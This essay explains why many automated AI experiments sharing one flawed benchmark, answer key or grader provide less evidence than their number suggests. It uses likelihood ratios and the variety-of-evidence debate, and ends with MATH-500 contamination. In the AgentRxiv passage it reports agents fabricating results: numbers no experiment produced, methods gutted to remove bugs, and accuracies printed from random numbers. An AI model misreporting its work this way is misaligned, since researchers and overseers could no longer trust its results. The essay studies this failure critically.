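# When many automated experiments share one flawed dataset, benchmark or grader

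## How automated experiments come to share a dataset, a grader and code

In automated research, AI agents propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments and report the results with little human help. So far, they have mostly studied AI itself, looking for better ways to train or prompt a language model. One system can run hundreds of experiments in a few days, and it often scores them all with the same test questions, answers and grading program. An error in any of these shared parts can skew all the results in the same direction, so anyone judging the results needs to know how much weight to give their agreement.

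In an invented example, fifty agents each test a version of one technique, telling a language model to work out its answer numerically before replying. They vary the wording, try different models and run on different days, but all use the same 500 mathematics questions. For 40 of these, the answer key wrongly gives a rounded decimal, such as 0.33 where the correct answer is 1/3. Without the instruction, a model answers "1/3" and is marked wrong, but with it the model answers "0.33" and is marked right. If the technique changes nothing else, each experiment finds a gain of about eight percentage points (40 questions in 500), and the fifty reports appear to replicate the same finding. With a correct key, the same answers would have shown a loss of about eight points.

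The 500 questions are a dataset, a collection of examples for training or testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or methods. The grader decides whether an answer is right. In the invented case it is an answer key. For computer code it is usually a set of tests, and for a research report it is often an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The harness is the code that feeds tasks to a model, collects its answers and computes the score. The dataset, grader and harness together make up the evaluator. It can be hard to tell from the scores alone which part is at fault. For example, a harness that cut off every answer at the slash would still have led to fifty mistaken reports, even if the key had accepted both "1/3" and "0.33".

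### One turn of the research cycle

An automated research system works in a loop. An agent reads a task description and some earlier findings, then proposes an idea. All the agents get the same description and usually run on the same language model, so their proposals have a common origin before any experiment begins.

Next the agent writes code. It usually builds on a library of helper functions for training and testing, and on an existing implementation of the baseline, the standard method that a new one has to beat. A bug in either carries over into every run that uses it. The agent then trains or prompts a model. All the runs typically use the same small model and the same training data.

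The agent sends the resulting answers to a scoring server, which hides the correct answers from the agent and returns a score. At this step, all agents share the same test questions, grader and harness. Finally, the agent posts its result, often with the code, to a forum where other agents read it, and the loop starts again. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude in a loop of this kind.

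The only things specific to a single run are its idea, the code for that idea, and its random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples. Repeating a run with a new seed therefore changes something that the runs did not share anyway.

### Random and systematic error

Random error differs from run to run and has no preferred direction. Systematic error pushes every run the same way. For the gain that run *i* reports, one can write

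measured gain = true gain + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *b* is the error that all runs share and *e*ᵢ is the run's own random error. Averaging *n* runs shrinks the random part: if a single run typically strays by σ, the average strays by σ/√*n*. It does nothing to *b*. In the invented case the true gain is −8 points and the faulty key adds 16. If each run strays by 3 points, the average of fifty strays by about 0.4, and the agents arrive at a gain of 8 points with a very narrow margin of error around it. Another thousand runs would narrow the margin further and leave the 8 where it is.

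The same source of error can be random in one design and systematic in another. A score near 70% on 500 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of about 2 points, from √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), because another draw of questions would have been a little easier or harder. This error would average out over fifty experiments if each used a separate draw, but not if they all used the same one. Even then, much of the shared error cancels when the experiments compare two methods on the same questions.

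A shared flaw can distort results in three places, and which conclusions remain valid depends on the place. Suppose the true scores are 70 for the baseline, 72 for method A and 70 for method B.

| | Baseline | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| Flaw inflates every score by 6 | 76 | 78 | 76 |
| Flaw deflates only the baseline, by 5 | 65 | 72 | 70 |
| Flaw rewards one kind of method, by 6 | 70 | 72 | 76 |

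Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can inflate every score. Claims about how good the model is are then wrong, but the ranking of methods may still be right, at least until scores are so close to 100% that no method has room to show an advantage. If a bug in the baseline's code lowers its score, the measured difference between two new methods, A and B, is still correct, but both appear to improve on the baseline when only A does. This flaw is easy to miss in a large programme because it makes every new idea look like a modest success.

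In the last row the ranking itself is wrong, as it was with the faulty key. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of benchmarks for research agents, describes a real test with this weakness. The test checks whether the citations in a machine-written literature review support its claims, but the score also counts cases where the program could not parse the citation format. A method that only tidied the format could therefore appear more faithful to its sources.

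### Why researchers share evaluators

There are good reasons to accept this risk. If two laboratories test their methods on different questions, a difference in scores may come from the questions, and a common benchmark rules that out. Good evaluators are also expensive to build. For RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks covered in Zhang and Zhou's survey, the human comparison required 61 experts to make 71 attempts of eight hours each. Repeating that for every new agent would be impractical. A single agreed score also gives a field a common target. Agents need one even more than people do, because they can only improve automatically on what a program can score.

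All three reasons are visible in *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025). Schmidgall and Moor set up a preprint server, an archive for papers without peer review, where groups of agents ("laboratories") upload reports and read one another's. The laboratories all tried to raise the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-4o mini on the same benchmark, MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, through better reasoning and prompting techniques. The agents themselves ran on another OpenAI model, o3-mini. Before each project, a laboratory read five earlier reports from the server and five papers from the ordinary literature.

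Over 40 reports, the best score of a single laboratory rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. The highest-scoring technique has the model follow several lines of reasoning and combines them according to signals of confidence. When Schmidgall and Moor cut off access to the earlier reports, the score stalled below 74%, so the agents seem to have built on one another's work. Three laboratories with identical set-ups, running in parallel, then produced 120 reports for about $280 and reached 79.8%.

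In total, 160 reports rely on one set of questions and one answer key, and every gain over plain prompting is measured from the same baseline of 70.2%. Each question is worth 0.2 percentage points, so the rise to 78.2% means the grader accepted 40 more answers, and an early record of 71.4% means it accepted six more. The laboratories also set their records on the test questions, choosing each new experiment based on earlier scores on the same test set. This practice, called adaptive reuse, can raise the best score even when the answer key is perfect.

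Some reports contained numbers that no experiment had produced. In other cases, the system's repair routine had removed a bug by deleting the core of the method, or had printed realistic accuracies generated from a random number. Schmidgall and Moor therefore had people verify each program's code and output before reporting its accuracy. This check catches faults specific to one run, but it would miss a wrong entry in the answer key because even a run with flawless code would contain the same error.

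On gpt-4o mini, the winning technique also raised scores on three benchmarks other than MATH-500: by 2.5 points on a test of graduate-level science, by 7.7 on a broad test of reasoning across subjects, and by 6.7 on medical licensing questions. A mistake in the MATH-500 key cannot explain those gains, so they are better evidence for the technique than another 40 reports on MATH-500 would have been. However, they do not confirm the full eight-point gain. Averaged over five models, the MATH-500 score rose by one point, from 82.3% to 83.3%, and the graduate science score fell slightly. Stronger models had less room to improve, which may account for part of the difference. The rest is probably because the technique was fitted to one model and one set of questions.

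### What automation adds

Human researchers have always shared benchmarks, and a flawed benchmark has always led many of them to the same errors. Automation changes this partly by increasing the number of experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy carried out 700 experiments in two days to find ways to speed up the training of a small language model. It found 20 improvements, which together also sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. Trying the changes on the larger model was a real test of them. The number of experiments shows how extensively the agent searched, but it doesn't add to the evidence from that test.

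Results also feed into further work sooner. Every other laboratory can read a report on AgentRxiv as soon as it is posted, whereas human groups usually have months in which somebody might notice that a baseline looks odd. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the problem to get worse once agents design their own metrics, because a flaw in a metric will then affect all the research that optimises against it. They are arguing about where automated research is heading and do not measure how often this happens now.

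They also point out that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes. There is some evidence for this. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked Agent Laboratory, the software behind AgentRxiv's laboratories, to pick four datasets from a list of 20, which they shuffled before each run. In 82.4% of the 945 runs that made a choice, the system picked the first four on the list, whatever they were. If the list had stayed in one order, as it would in ordinary use, about four runs in five would have picked the same four datasets without any agent having judged them suitable. Agents can also propose similar ideas. When Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposed methods relied on one published technique.

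Switching to another company's model may help less than expected. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 research runs by eight combinations of model and agent software, and found the same patterns of failure in all eight, including those with the strongest models. This does not show that different models make the same mistake on the same question, which would matter most for a shared flaw, but it is some evidence against treating a different model as an independent check.

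Meanwhile, fewer people read what the agents produce. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid about $9 each for 117 papers, and at that price reading a paper costs far more than writing it. Reading only the finished paper also misses faults. AI reviewers who could open the code and logs gave these papers lower scores than a reviewer who saw only the manuscript, and the reported results failed to match the underlying files in 5% to 77% of papers, depending on the agent. Luo and colleagues tested an AI auditor that looked for four kinds of methodological fault. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with logs and code.

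Programs do most of the grading, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues describes how. Some benchmarks hide the test answers and score the agent's predictions, as MLE-bench does for 75 data-science competitions. Others give an AI judge a list of criteria. AstaBench, a suite of research tasks, checks the report against the code and other files. In 16% of its assessments, the report appeared to satisfy a criterion but the code or other files contradicted it. People spot-checked 50 of the scores and judged 92% of them correct.

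Human checks of this sort cover less than they appear to. For one benchmark of machine-written literature surveys, experts ranked the surveys, and their rankings gave some support to the automatic scores for structure and content. The experts did not check the separate citation scores, which an automatic judge assigns with access only to the titles and abstracts of the cited papers. A hundred agents could compete on this expert-validated benchmark and be ranked by citation scores that no one had tested.

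## How much many results can prove when one flaw could explain them all

Whether fifty agreeing reports should convince a reader depends on how likely the same reports would have been if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the results are if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the claim after seeing the results equal the odds before multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 9 turns even odds into 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

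Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) point out in *Phantom Evidence* that the size of the ratio usually depends mostly on how likely a positive result is when the claim is false. Good methods nearly always look good, but bad ones sometimes do too. Their example is software that uses a person's brain activity to reconstruct the picture they were looking at. Suppose a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time, and a spurious one does 90% of the time because the image generator fills in plausible detail. The ratio for a realistic picture is then only 1.06. If the software must instead pick out the true picture from 100 candidates, a genuine method might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, for a ratio of 90.

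When results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two results with a ratio of 9 each give a combined ratio of 81. Results are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the claim is true, seeing one doesn't help us predict the next. Results from experiments that share an evaluator aren't independent, because a flaw that causes one result is likely to cause another.

### One evaluator and *n* positive results

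Suppose experiments test the claim that a technique makes a language model more accurate, and a result is positive if the experiment reports a gain. With a sound evaluator, an experiment gives a positive result with probability *a* if the claim is true and *b* if it is false. One positive result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *a*/*b*, and *n* independent ones multiply them by (*a*/*b*)ⁿ. For *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, that factor is 9ⁿ.

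Now suppose all the experiments use one evaluator, which is flawed with probability *q*. A flawed evaluator gives a positive result with probability *f*, whether or not the claim is true. The answer key that accepted only rounded decimals was flawed in this way. It rewarded the technique in every run, so its *f* was close to 1.

If the claim is true, *n* positive results can come about in two ways. The evaluator may be sound and all the experiments positive, which has probability (1 − *q*)*a*ⁿ, or it may be flawed and all of them positive, which has probability *q f*ⁿ. If the claim is false, *b* takes the place of *a* and the flawed case stays the same. Dividing one total by the other gives

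likelihood ratio = [(1 − *q*)*a*ⁿ + *q f*ⁿ] / [(1 − *q*)*b*ⁿ + *q f*ⁿ]

The table uses a 5% chance of a flaw that always produces a positive result (*q* = 0.05, *f* = 1), with *a* and *b* as before. The last column assumes the claim had even odds of being true before any results.

| Positive results | Ratio if independent | Ratio with one shared evaluator | Chance that the evaluator is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
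| 1 | 9 | 6.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 81 | 13.8 | 11% |
| 3 | 729 | 14.6 | 13% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 12.2 | 15% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 7.6 | 23% |
| 50 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.1 | 95% |

A reader who treated ten results as independent would overstate the ratio by a factor of about 460 million. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the term "phantom evidence" for this kind of gap between the evidence an observer credits and the evidence that exists.

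The ratio has a ceiling because the term *q f*ⁿ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. When *f* = 1, the denominator is at least *q* and the numerator is at most 1, so the ratio stays below 1/*q*, which here is 20. Even with perfectly sensitive experiments (*a* = 1), the ratio is 6.9 after one result, 16.8 after two and 19.6 after three, then stays just under 20. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 requires *q* to be about 1% or less, and no number of experiments can make up for a larger *q*. The same ceiling applies to an overall safety assessment, a single judgement drawn from many studies, if all the studies rely on the same evaluator.

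The starting odds also matter, and they may be poor for ideas that agents produce with little effort. If one idea in ten works, the highest ratio in the table, 14.6, raises the probability from 10% to 62%. If somebody then audits the evaluator, finds nothing, and can reasonably lower *q* to 1%, three positive results have a ratio of 67, which makes the probability 88%. A thousand further runs without the audit could not have raised it that far. Nobody knows *q* exactly, so a careful reader will try a range of values. Multiplying the results together as if they were independent assumes that *q* is zero.

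*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of the same limit in cryptography. To check whether a large number is prime, a program applies a randomised test that wrongly accepts a composite number at most one time in four. Repeating the test *k* times lowers this to 4⁻ᵏ, so 64 repetitions should reduce the chance of error to 2⁻¹²⁸, a usual target. However, every repetition runs the same code from the same memory. Gunn and colleagues estimate a chance of 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that, over a month, a stray memory error flips one particular bit and makes the program accept every number. If *p* is this chance, the overall error rate is 4⁻ᵏ(1 − *p*) + *p*, which never falls below *p*, and *p* is more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. Error-correcting memory lowers *p* and brings the program very close to the target.

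### Why unanimity can lower support

In the table, the shared-evaluator ratio peaks at three results and then falls, even though every new result is positive. It falls because a sound evaluator should sometimes return a negative result for a true claim. With *a* = 0.9, it would return ten positives in a row about 35% of the time and fifty in a row about 0.5% of the time, whereas a flawed evaluator would do so every time. A long unbroken run of positives is therefore good evidence of a flaw, and results from a flawed evaluator carry no information about the claim. After fifty positives, the odds are almost back to where they started.

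Gunn and colleagues work this out for police line-ups. They use rates from an experiment with a staged crime, in which 52% of witnesses picked out the culprit when he was present and would choose an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Suppose that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52% with thirteen. If only one line-up in 10,000 is this badly run, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten are still weaker evidence than three.

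Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges condemned. The calculation is only a rough guide here because judges talk to one another, as the researchers acknowledge, but it shows why somebody might have wanted such a rule.

A single negative result can make a body of results more convincing. Suppose the flawed evaluator in the example gives a positive result 99% of the time, so a negative one is still possible. Ten positives out of ten then have a likelihood ratio of about 8. Nine out of ten have a ratio of about 82, because a negative result is much more likely if the evaluator is working.

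Unanimous results are more suspicious when the experiments should be noisy. If the true gain is 2 points and each run has a random error of 3 points, about three runs in four would show a gain. Ten runs out of ten would show one only about once in twenty tries, so a reader might reasonably ask what else the runs have in common. If the true gain is 20 points, nearly every run would show a gain, and unanimity is expected. This reasoning also requires a full record, because if agents post their successes and discard their failures, the reports will be unanimous even when the evaluator is sound.

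The two-state model is a simplification, since real flaws vary in size. Gunn and colleagues used two states because they had no data on how the sizes are distributed. They also note that the long-run behaviour changes if a flawed test can still tell true from false a little. Suppose the flawed evaluator gives a positive result 99% of the time for a true claim and 95% for a false one. In the running example, the ratio then rises to about 17 at three results, falls to about 7 at thirty-five and recovers to about 62 at a hundred, which is roughly what two results from a good evaluator would give. By the hundredth result, the reader is nearly sure that the evaluator is flawed, but the small amount of evidence in each result has added up.

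### The effective number of results

A common way to allow for dependence is to ask how many independent results would carry as much information as the correlated ones. This is the effective number of results. Suppose that *n* experiments measure the same gain, that each has a random error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

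σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

An average of *m* independent results would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With *n* = 100 and ρ = 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Raising *n* to 1,000 increases it only to 4.98, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. A correlation of 0.1, which most people would consider small, limits it to 10.

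The formula suits random errors that the runs share. In an earlier example, the draw of 500 test questions gave a standard error of about 2 points, and each run varied by another 3 points. If fifty runs on the same questions are used to estimate a model's accuracy, the shared fraction of the variance, ρ, is 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31. The fifty runs then give about as much information as three independent ones.

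The formula greatly overstates the evidence when the evaluator may be flawed. With a 5% chance of a flaw that always gives a positive result, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20, but using 4.8 results in place of 100 gives 9 to the power 4.8, or nearly 39,000. Kamitani and Shirakawa derive the same effective number from the information that correlated measurements carry about their mean. They warn that it translates into a likelihood ratio only when the errors are normally distributed with known correlations and the claim concerns a shift in the mean. Even then, the result holds on average, not for each set of data.

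The more serious trouble is the shared error *b* in the earlier equation for a measured gain, here renamed β because *b* is now a probability. The average squared error of the combined estimate is

β² + σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

Only the second term depends on *n*. With σ = 3, ρ = 0.2 and β = 5, the estimated gain typically differs from the true gain by 5.18 points, to two decimal places, whether there are a hundred experiments or ten thousand.

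Estimating ρ won't reveal the bias either if all the data come from one evaluator. A constant error moves every result by the same amount and leaves the scatter unchanged. In the invented case of the faulty key, the fifty runs varied independently around their common average, so an analyst would have estimated a correlation of zero and an effective number of fifty, even though the answer was 16 points off. An analyst can detect the bias from the data only by comparing results from different evaluators.

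### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

The obvious remedy is to vary the evidence. Philosophers of science call the principle behind this the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. The thesis has exceptions, and the dispute about when it fails bears directly on shared evaluators.

Evidence can look varied when it isn't. In a 1981 paper (reprinted in Soler, Trizio and colleagues' *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, 2012), William Wimsatt calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. He warns that robustness is an illusion when those methods share a hidden assumption. His example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they benefit a whole group. Almost all of twelve mathematical models, some by supporters of the idea and some by opponents,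 implied that group selection would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found it strong enough to outweigh opposing selection on individuals.

Wade re-examined the models and found that each made at least three of the same five simplifying assumptions, and five of the models made all five. The assumptions were unrealistic, and each one on its own made group selection look weaker. For example, the models let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, which matters far more. Even people who wanted the opposite answer had built in the same errors. Wimsatt traces the assumptions to a shared habit of thinking of groups as just collections of individuals. The case suggests that counting how many authors, or agents, agree is no substitute for checking what their methods have in common.

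Positive readings from independent sources can support a hypothesis less than the same number from a single source, as Bovens and Hartmann show in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. Their instrument is either fully reliable, with probability *r*, or a randomiser that gives a positive reading with probability α whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positive readings from one such instrument give stronger support than one from each of two independent instruments whenever (1 − α)(1 − *r*) is greater than one half.

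Suppose an instrument that tests a claim directly has a 30% chance of being reliable, and otherwise gives positive readings at random 10% of the time. Two positives from the same instrument have a likelihood ratio of about 44, while two positives from separate instruments have a ratio of about 28. An unreliable instrument would give two positives in a row only 1% of the time, so the repeated reading shows that the instrument probably works. Here, that supports the claim more than using a second instrument would.

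The counterexample depends on assuming that a bad instrument gives an independent random result for each reading, even when both readings come from the same broken device. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to this assumption and modelled an unreliable source as systematically biased, stuck on "yes" or stuck on "no". With the same numbers as before, and α now the chance that a bad instrument is stuck on "yes", two positives from one instrument have a ratio of only 5.3, the same as one positive, because the repetition adds nothing. Two positives from two instruments still have a ratio of 28, so the variety-of-evidence thesis holds again when one compares full independence with full dependence.

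A wrong answer key behaves like Claveau's source, with *f* = 1 in the likelihood-ratio model above. A harness that crashes at random and records arbitrary scores would be closer to a randomiser. Repetition helps in that case. With *f* = 0.5, the ratio is about 360 after five positive results and still rising. Most of the flaws that matter for automated research are more like the wrong answer key, so I don't expect the randomiser counterexample to apply to many large programmes.

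Even so, more varied evidence does not always give stronger confirmation. Sources can be more or less independent, and Claveau found that a small increase in independence can weaken confirmation, though only when the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier then found exceptions with much more reliable sources. In their model, a hypothesis has several testable consequences, and the evidence can vary both in which consequence it tests and in which source reports on that consequence.

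In one of their examples, a source is 75% likely to be reliable. If it is unreliable, there is a 33% chance that it always says yes. Each consequence has a 33% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Starting from 50%, one positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. A positive report from the same source about a different consequence then lowers it to 67%, because two such unlikely consequences both holding is less likely than the source always saying yes. The probability that the source always says yes rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. If the second report had been about the first consequence again, the probability of the hypothesis would have stayed at 79%.

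Something similar could happen when one harness scores a technique on several benchmarks. If even a good technique was unlikely to improve on each benchmark, gains on all of them may point to a flaw in the harness. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is an "exception-prone rule of thumb". But their exceptions do not include the choice between one evaluator and two fully independent ones. With biased sources, independent reliability gave stronger confirmation than shared reliability for all values of the parameters. Independence helps because two evaluators that each have a separate 5% chance of a flaw will both be flawed in only 1 case in 400.

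Later work asks when variety helps and what counts as variety. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, varied the assumptions about reliability and found that the value of consistent results depends on how one models an unreliable source. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, rejects the existing formal definitions of diversity and proposes one based on explanation. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of that account when the agreeing results come from models, so the matter is not settled. The explanatory approach is still useful for judging automated research, because one can ask what else would have produced the earlier results and whether the new experiment would then have come out differently. If the rival explanation is a wrong answer key, repeating the experiment with a new random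 seed would not test it, but grading with a newly written key would.

### When a shared evaluator does no harm

A flaw that shifts every score equally doesn't change the gain over the baseline, as the earlier table of true and distorted scores shows. In the likelihood-ratio model, an evaluator with such a flaw gives positive results with the same probabilities *a* and *b* as a sound one, so the ratio is again (*a*/*b*)ⁿ. For a claim about a gain, *q* is therefore the chance of a flaw that shifts the two methods' scores by different amounts, which may be much smaller than the chance of any flaw.

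Random grading errors only partly cancel out. Suppose a grader reverses 8% of its verdicts, regardless of which method produced the answer. A method with true accuracy *p* then scores 0.08 + 0.84*p* on average, so a true gain of 2 points shows up as about 1.7. The average scores rank the methods correctly but understate the gain. This is no longer guaranteed if the grader errs more often on one method's answers, for example because they are longer or use an unusual format.

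A flaw that pushes results in one direction also doesn't weaken the evidence from results that go the other way. If a broken evaluator always reports a gain, a report of no gain cannot have come from it. With the figures above, one negative result divides the odds that the claim is true by nine, just as it would if the evaluator were known to be sound.

Finally, a flaw may be too small to explain the result. One wrong entry in an answer key can change a measured gain by up to two questions, if it credits the new method's wrong answer and rejects the baseline's right one. Ten wrong entries in a key of 500 could therefore account for at most 4 points of an 8-point gain. For errors in the key to explain all 40 of the extra answers accepted in Schmidgall and Moor's experiment, at least 20 entries would have to be wrong in the new method's favour.

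## Checking the dataset for wrong answers and for questions seen in training

MATH-500, the benchmark behind all 160 AgentRxiv reports, was also the main test in a group of 2025 papers by human researchers whose agreement turned out to be weak evidence. The papers studied reinforcement learning, in which a model answers practice questions, a program rewards some of the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Several groups found that scores rose even with little or no information about which answers were correct. They used a single labelled question, rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often, or rewarded the model's confidence. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500 and two collections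 of American competition problems, AMC and AIME.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps with different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewards for matching a wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and rewards assigned by coin toss, which carry no information about correctness, raised it by 21.4.

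The coin toss is a placebo because it contains no information about mathematics. A gain of about 20 points on this model and benchmark is therefore likely whether or not a new reward is any good. Such a gain is almost no evidence that the reward teaches the model something (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), and ten papers reporting it are no better. Shao and colleagues tried two of the published methods on ten models, and both worked consistently on Qwen but mostly failed on Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Some papers also understated the model's score before training, a separate fault that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked for by comparing the reported scores with official ones.

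Other conclusions drawn from the same model and benchmark need the same caution, including the conclusion that wrong labels hardly matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys studies of faulty rewards. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

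### Evidence that Qwen had seen the questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data contained the test questions, so they gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right final answer for 53.6%, despite seeing only part of each question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any of the 100 newer problems in a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, so Qwen had no general ability to guess how a mathematics problem ends.

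They then repeated the training experiment on questions that could not have leaked. A program generated arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, with between 1 and 20 steps of calculation. The answers often ran to many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have paid out. For a model's answer *a* and the true answer *b*, the correct reward was instead

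1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 99.5 where the truth is 100 earns about 0.75.

Wu and colleagues trained on 700 problems and tested on another 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains at most, and these faded when the problems had ten steps instead of five. Inverted rewards, which reward wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

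They conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 because they help the model retrieve memorised answers. The results fit this explanation, but the new test also differed from MATH-500 in being pure calculation, with no problem to interpret, and in using a graded reward. Either difference might have removed the gain.

### Whether memory explains the whole gain

A model can be good at a type of problem without having seen the test. A separate team, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for a task of this kind and settled on "Operation", a part of the logic benchmark KOR-Bench. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B could often solve its questions within several attempts, but neither could complete a truncated one. The team trained both models with several rewards and measured accuracy in per cent:

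| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 32.5 | 60.4 |
| Correct answers | 71.0 | 82.4 | 38.6 | 76.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| Answer format only | 55.3 | 37.2 | 31.5 | 68.8 |

Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation. They also raised Llama's score on Operation, although they lowered it on MATH-500. One explanation is that weak rewards bring out abilities a model already has, so they work wherever the model is already fairly good. Part of the gain on Operation probably came from how the models formatted their answers, since rewarding format alone added 10 points for Qwen and, for Llama, almost as many points as random rewards did.

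*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from random rewards on freshly generated arithmetic problems. It compares two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of general training and one from slightly later, after training on more carefully selected material had begun. In 16 paired runs, both copies were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later copy generated the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. The best run rose from 13.5% to 57%, but this means little on its own because it is the highest of 16. The later copy's average gain is hard to explain by leaked questions, though it could still reflect practice on similar problems, because the selected material included data aimed at particular tasks.

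There is also evidence of memorisation from inside the model. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B as it trained on incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the probability it assigned to the correct answers rose while the text as a whole became less predictable to it. In Llama and OLMo, both the answers and the text became less predictable. The researchers traced the effect to a few middle layers and could strengthen or suppress it by scaling particular neurons there. If they are right, contamination raises scores more for methods that make recall more likely, so it can change the ranking of methods.

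Their case is weaker for MinervaMath, which they chose as a second contaminated benchmark because its scores changed so much under spurious rewards. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of each MinervaMath problem, it completed only 1 of the 272. It would be circular to infer contamination from a large gain and then use contamination to explain that gain.

Rewards assigned by coin toss should on average push the model in no direction, so it is also unclear how they can have any effect. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word at 50% can rise to 60%. A word at 85% would have a limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping doesn't restrain its rise and existing habits grow stronger. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, has a habit of writing Python code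 while reasoning, without running it. The share of its answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject this explanation because Qwen's scores often improved when they switched clipping off. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. As evidence against contamination, they report that a Llama model trained on a stronger model's output also gained from random rewards. But its base model and its teacher were both contaminated with MATH-500, so this result does not rule out memorization.

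Memory of leaked questions and existing ability probably both contributed to the gains. Under either explanation, a gain on Qwen does not show that the new reward taught the model anything, so the distinction hardly matters for judging the 2025 papers. It matters more for designing the next experiment. Fresh questions would be enough if leaked questions were the whole problem, but if random rewards also bring out existing skills, a new method needs a random-reward control and a second model family even when no test questions have leaked.

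### Searching the training data

Where the training data are available, the simplest check for contamination is to search them for the test questions. A common rule flags any question that shares 13 consecutive words with a training document. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of the 450 questions in one logic test overlapped with the training data, because both came from the same pool. The original script had checked the other sources but skipped this pool, which its builders assumed was for testing only. Removing the overlapping questions changed individual results by 0.7 to 22.2 points. An auditor should run the search on every source, including those that are supposed to be separate.

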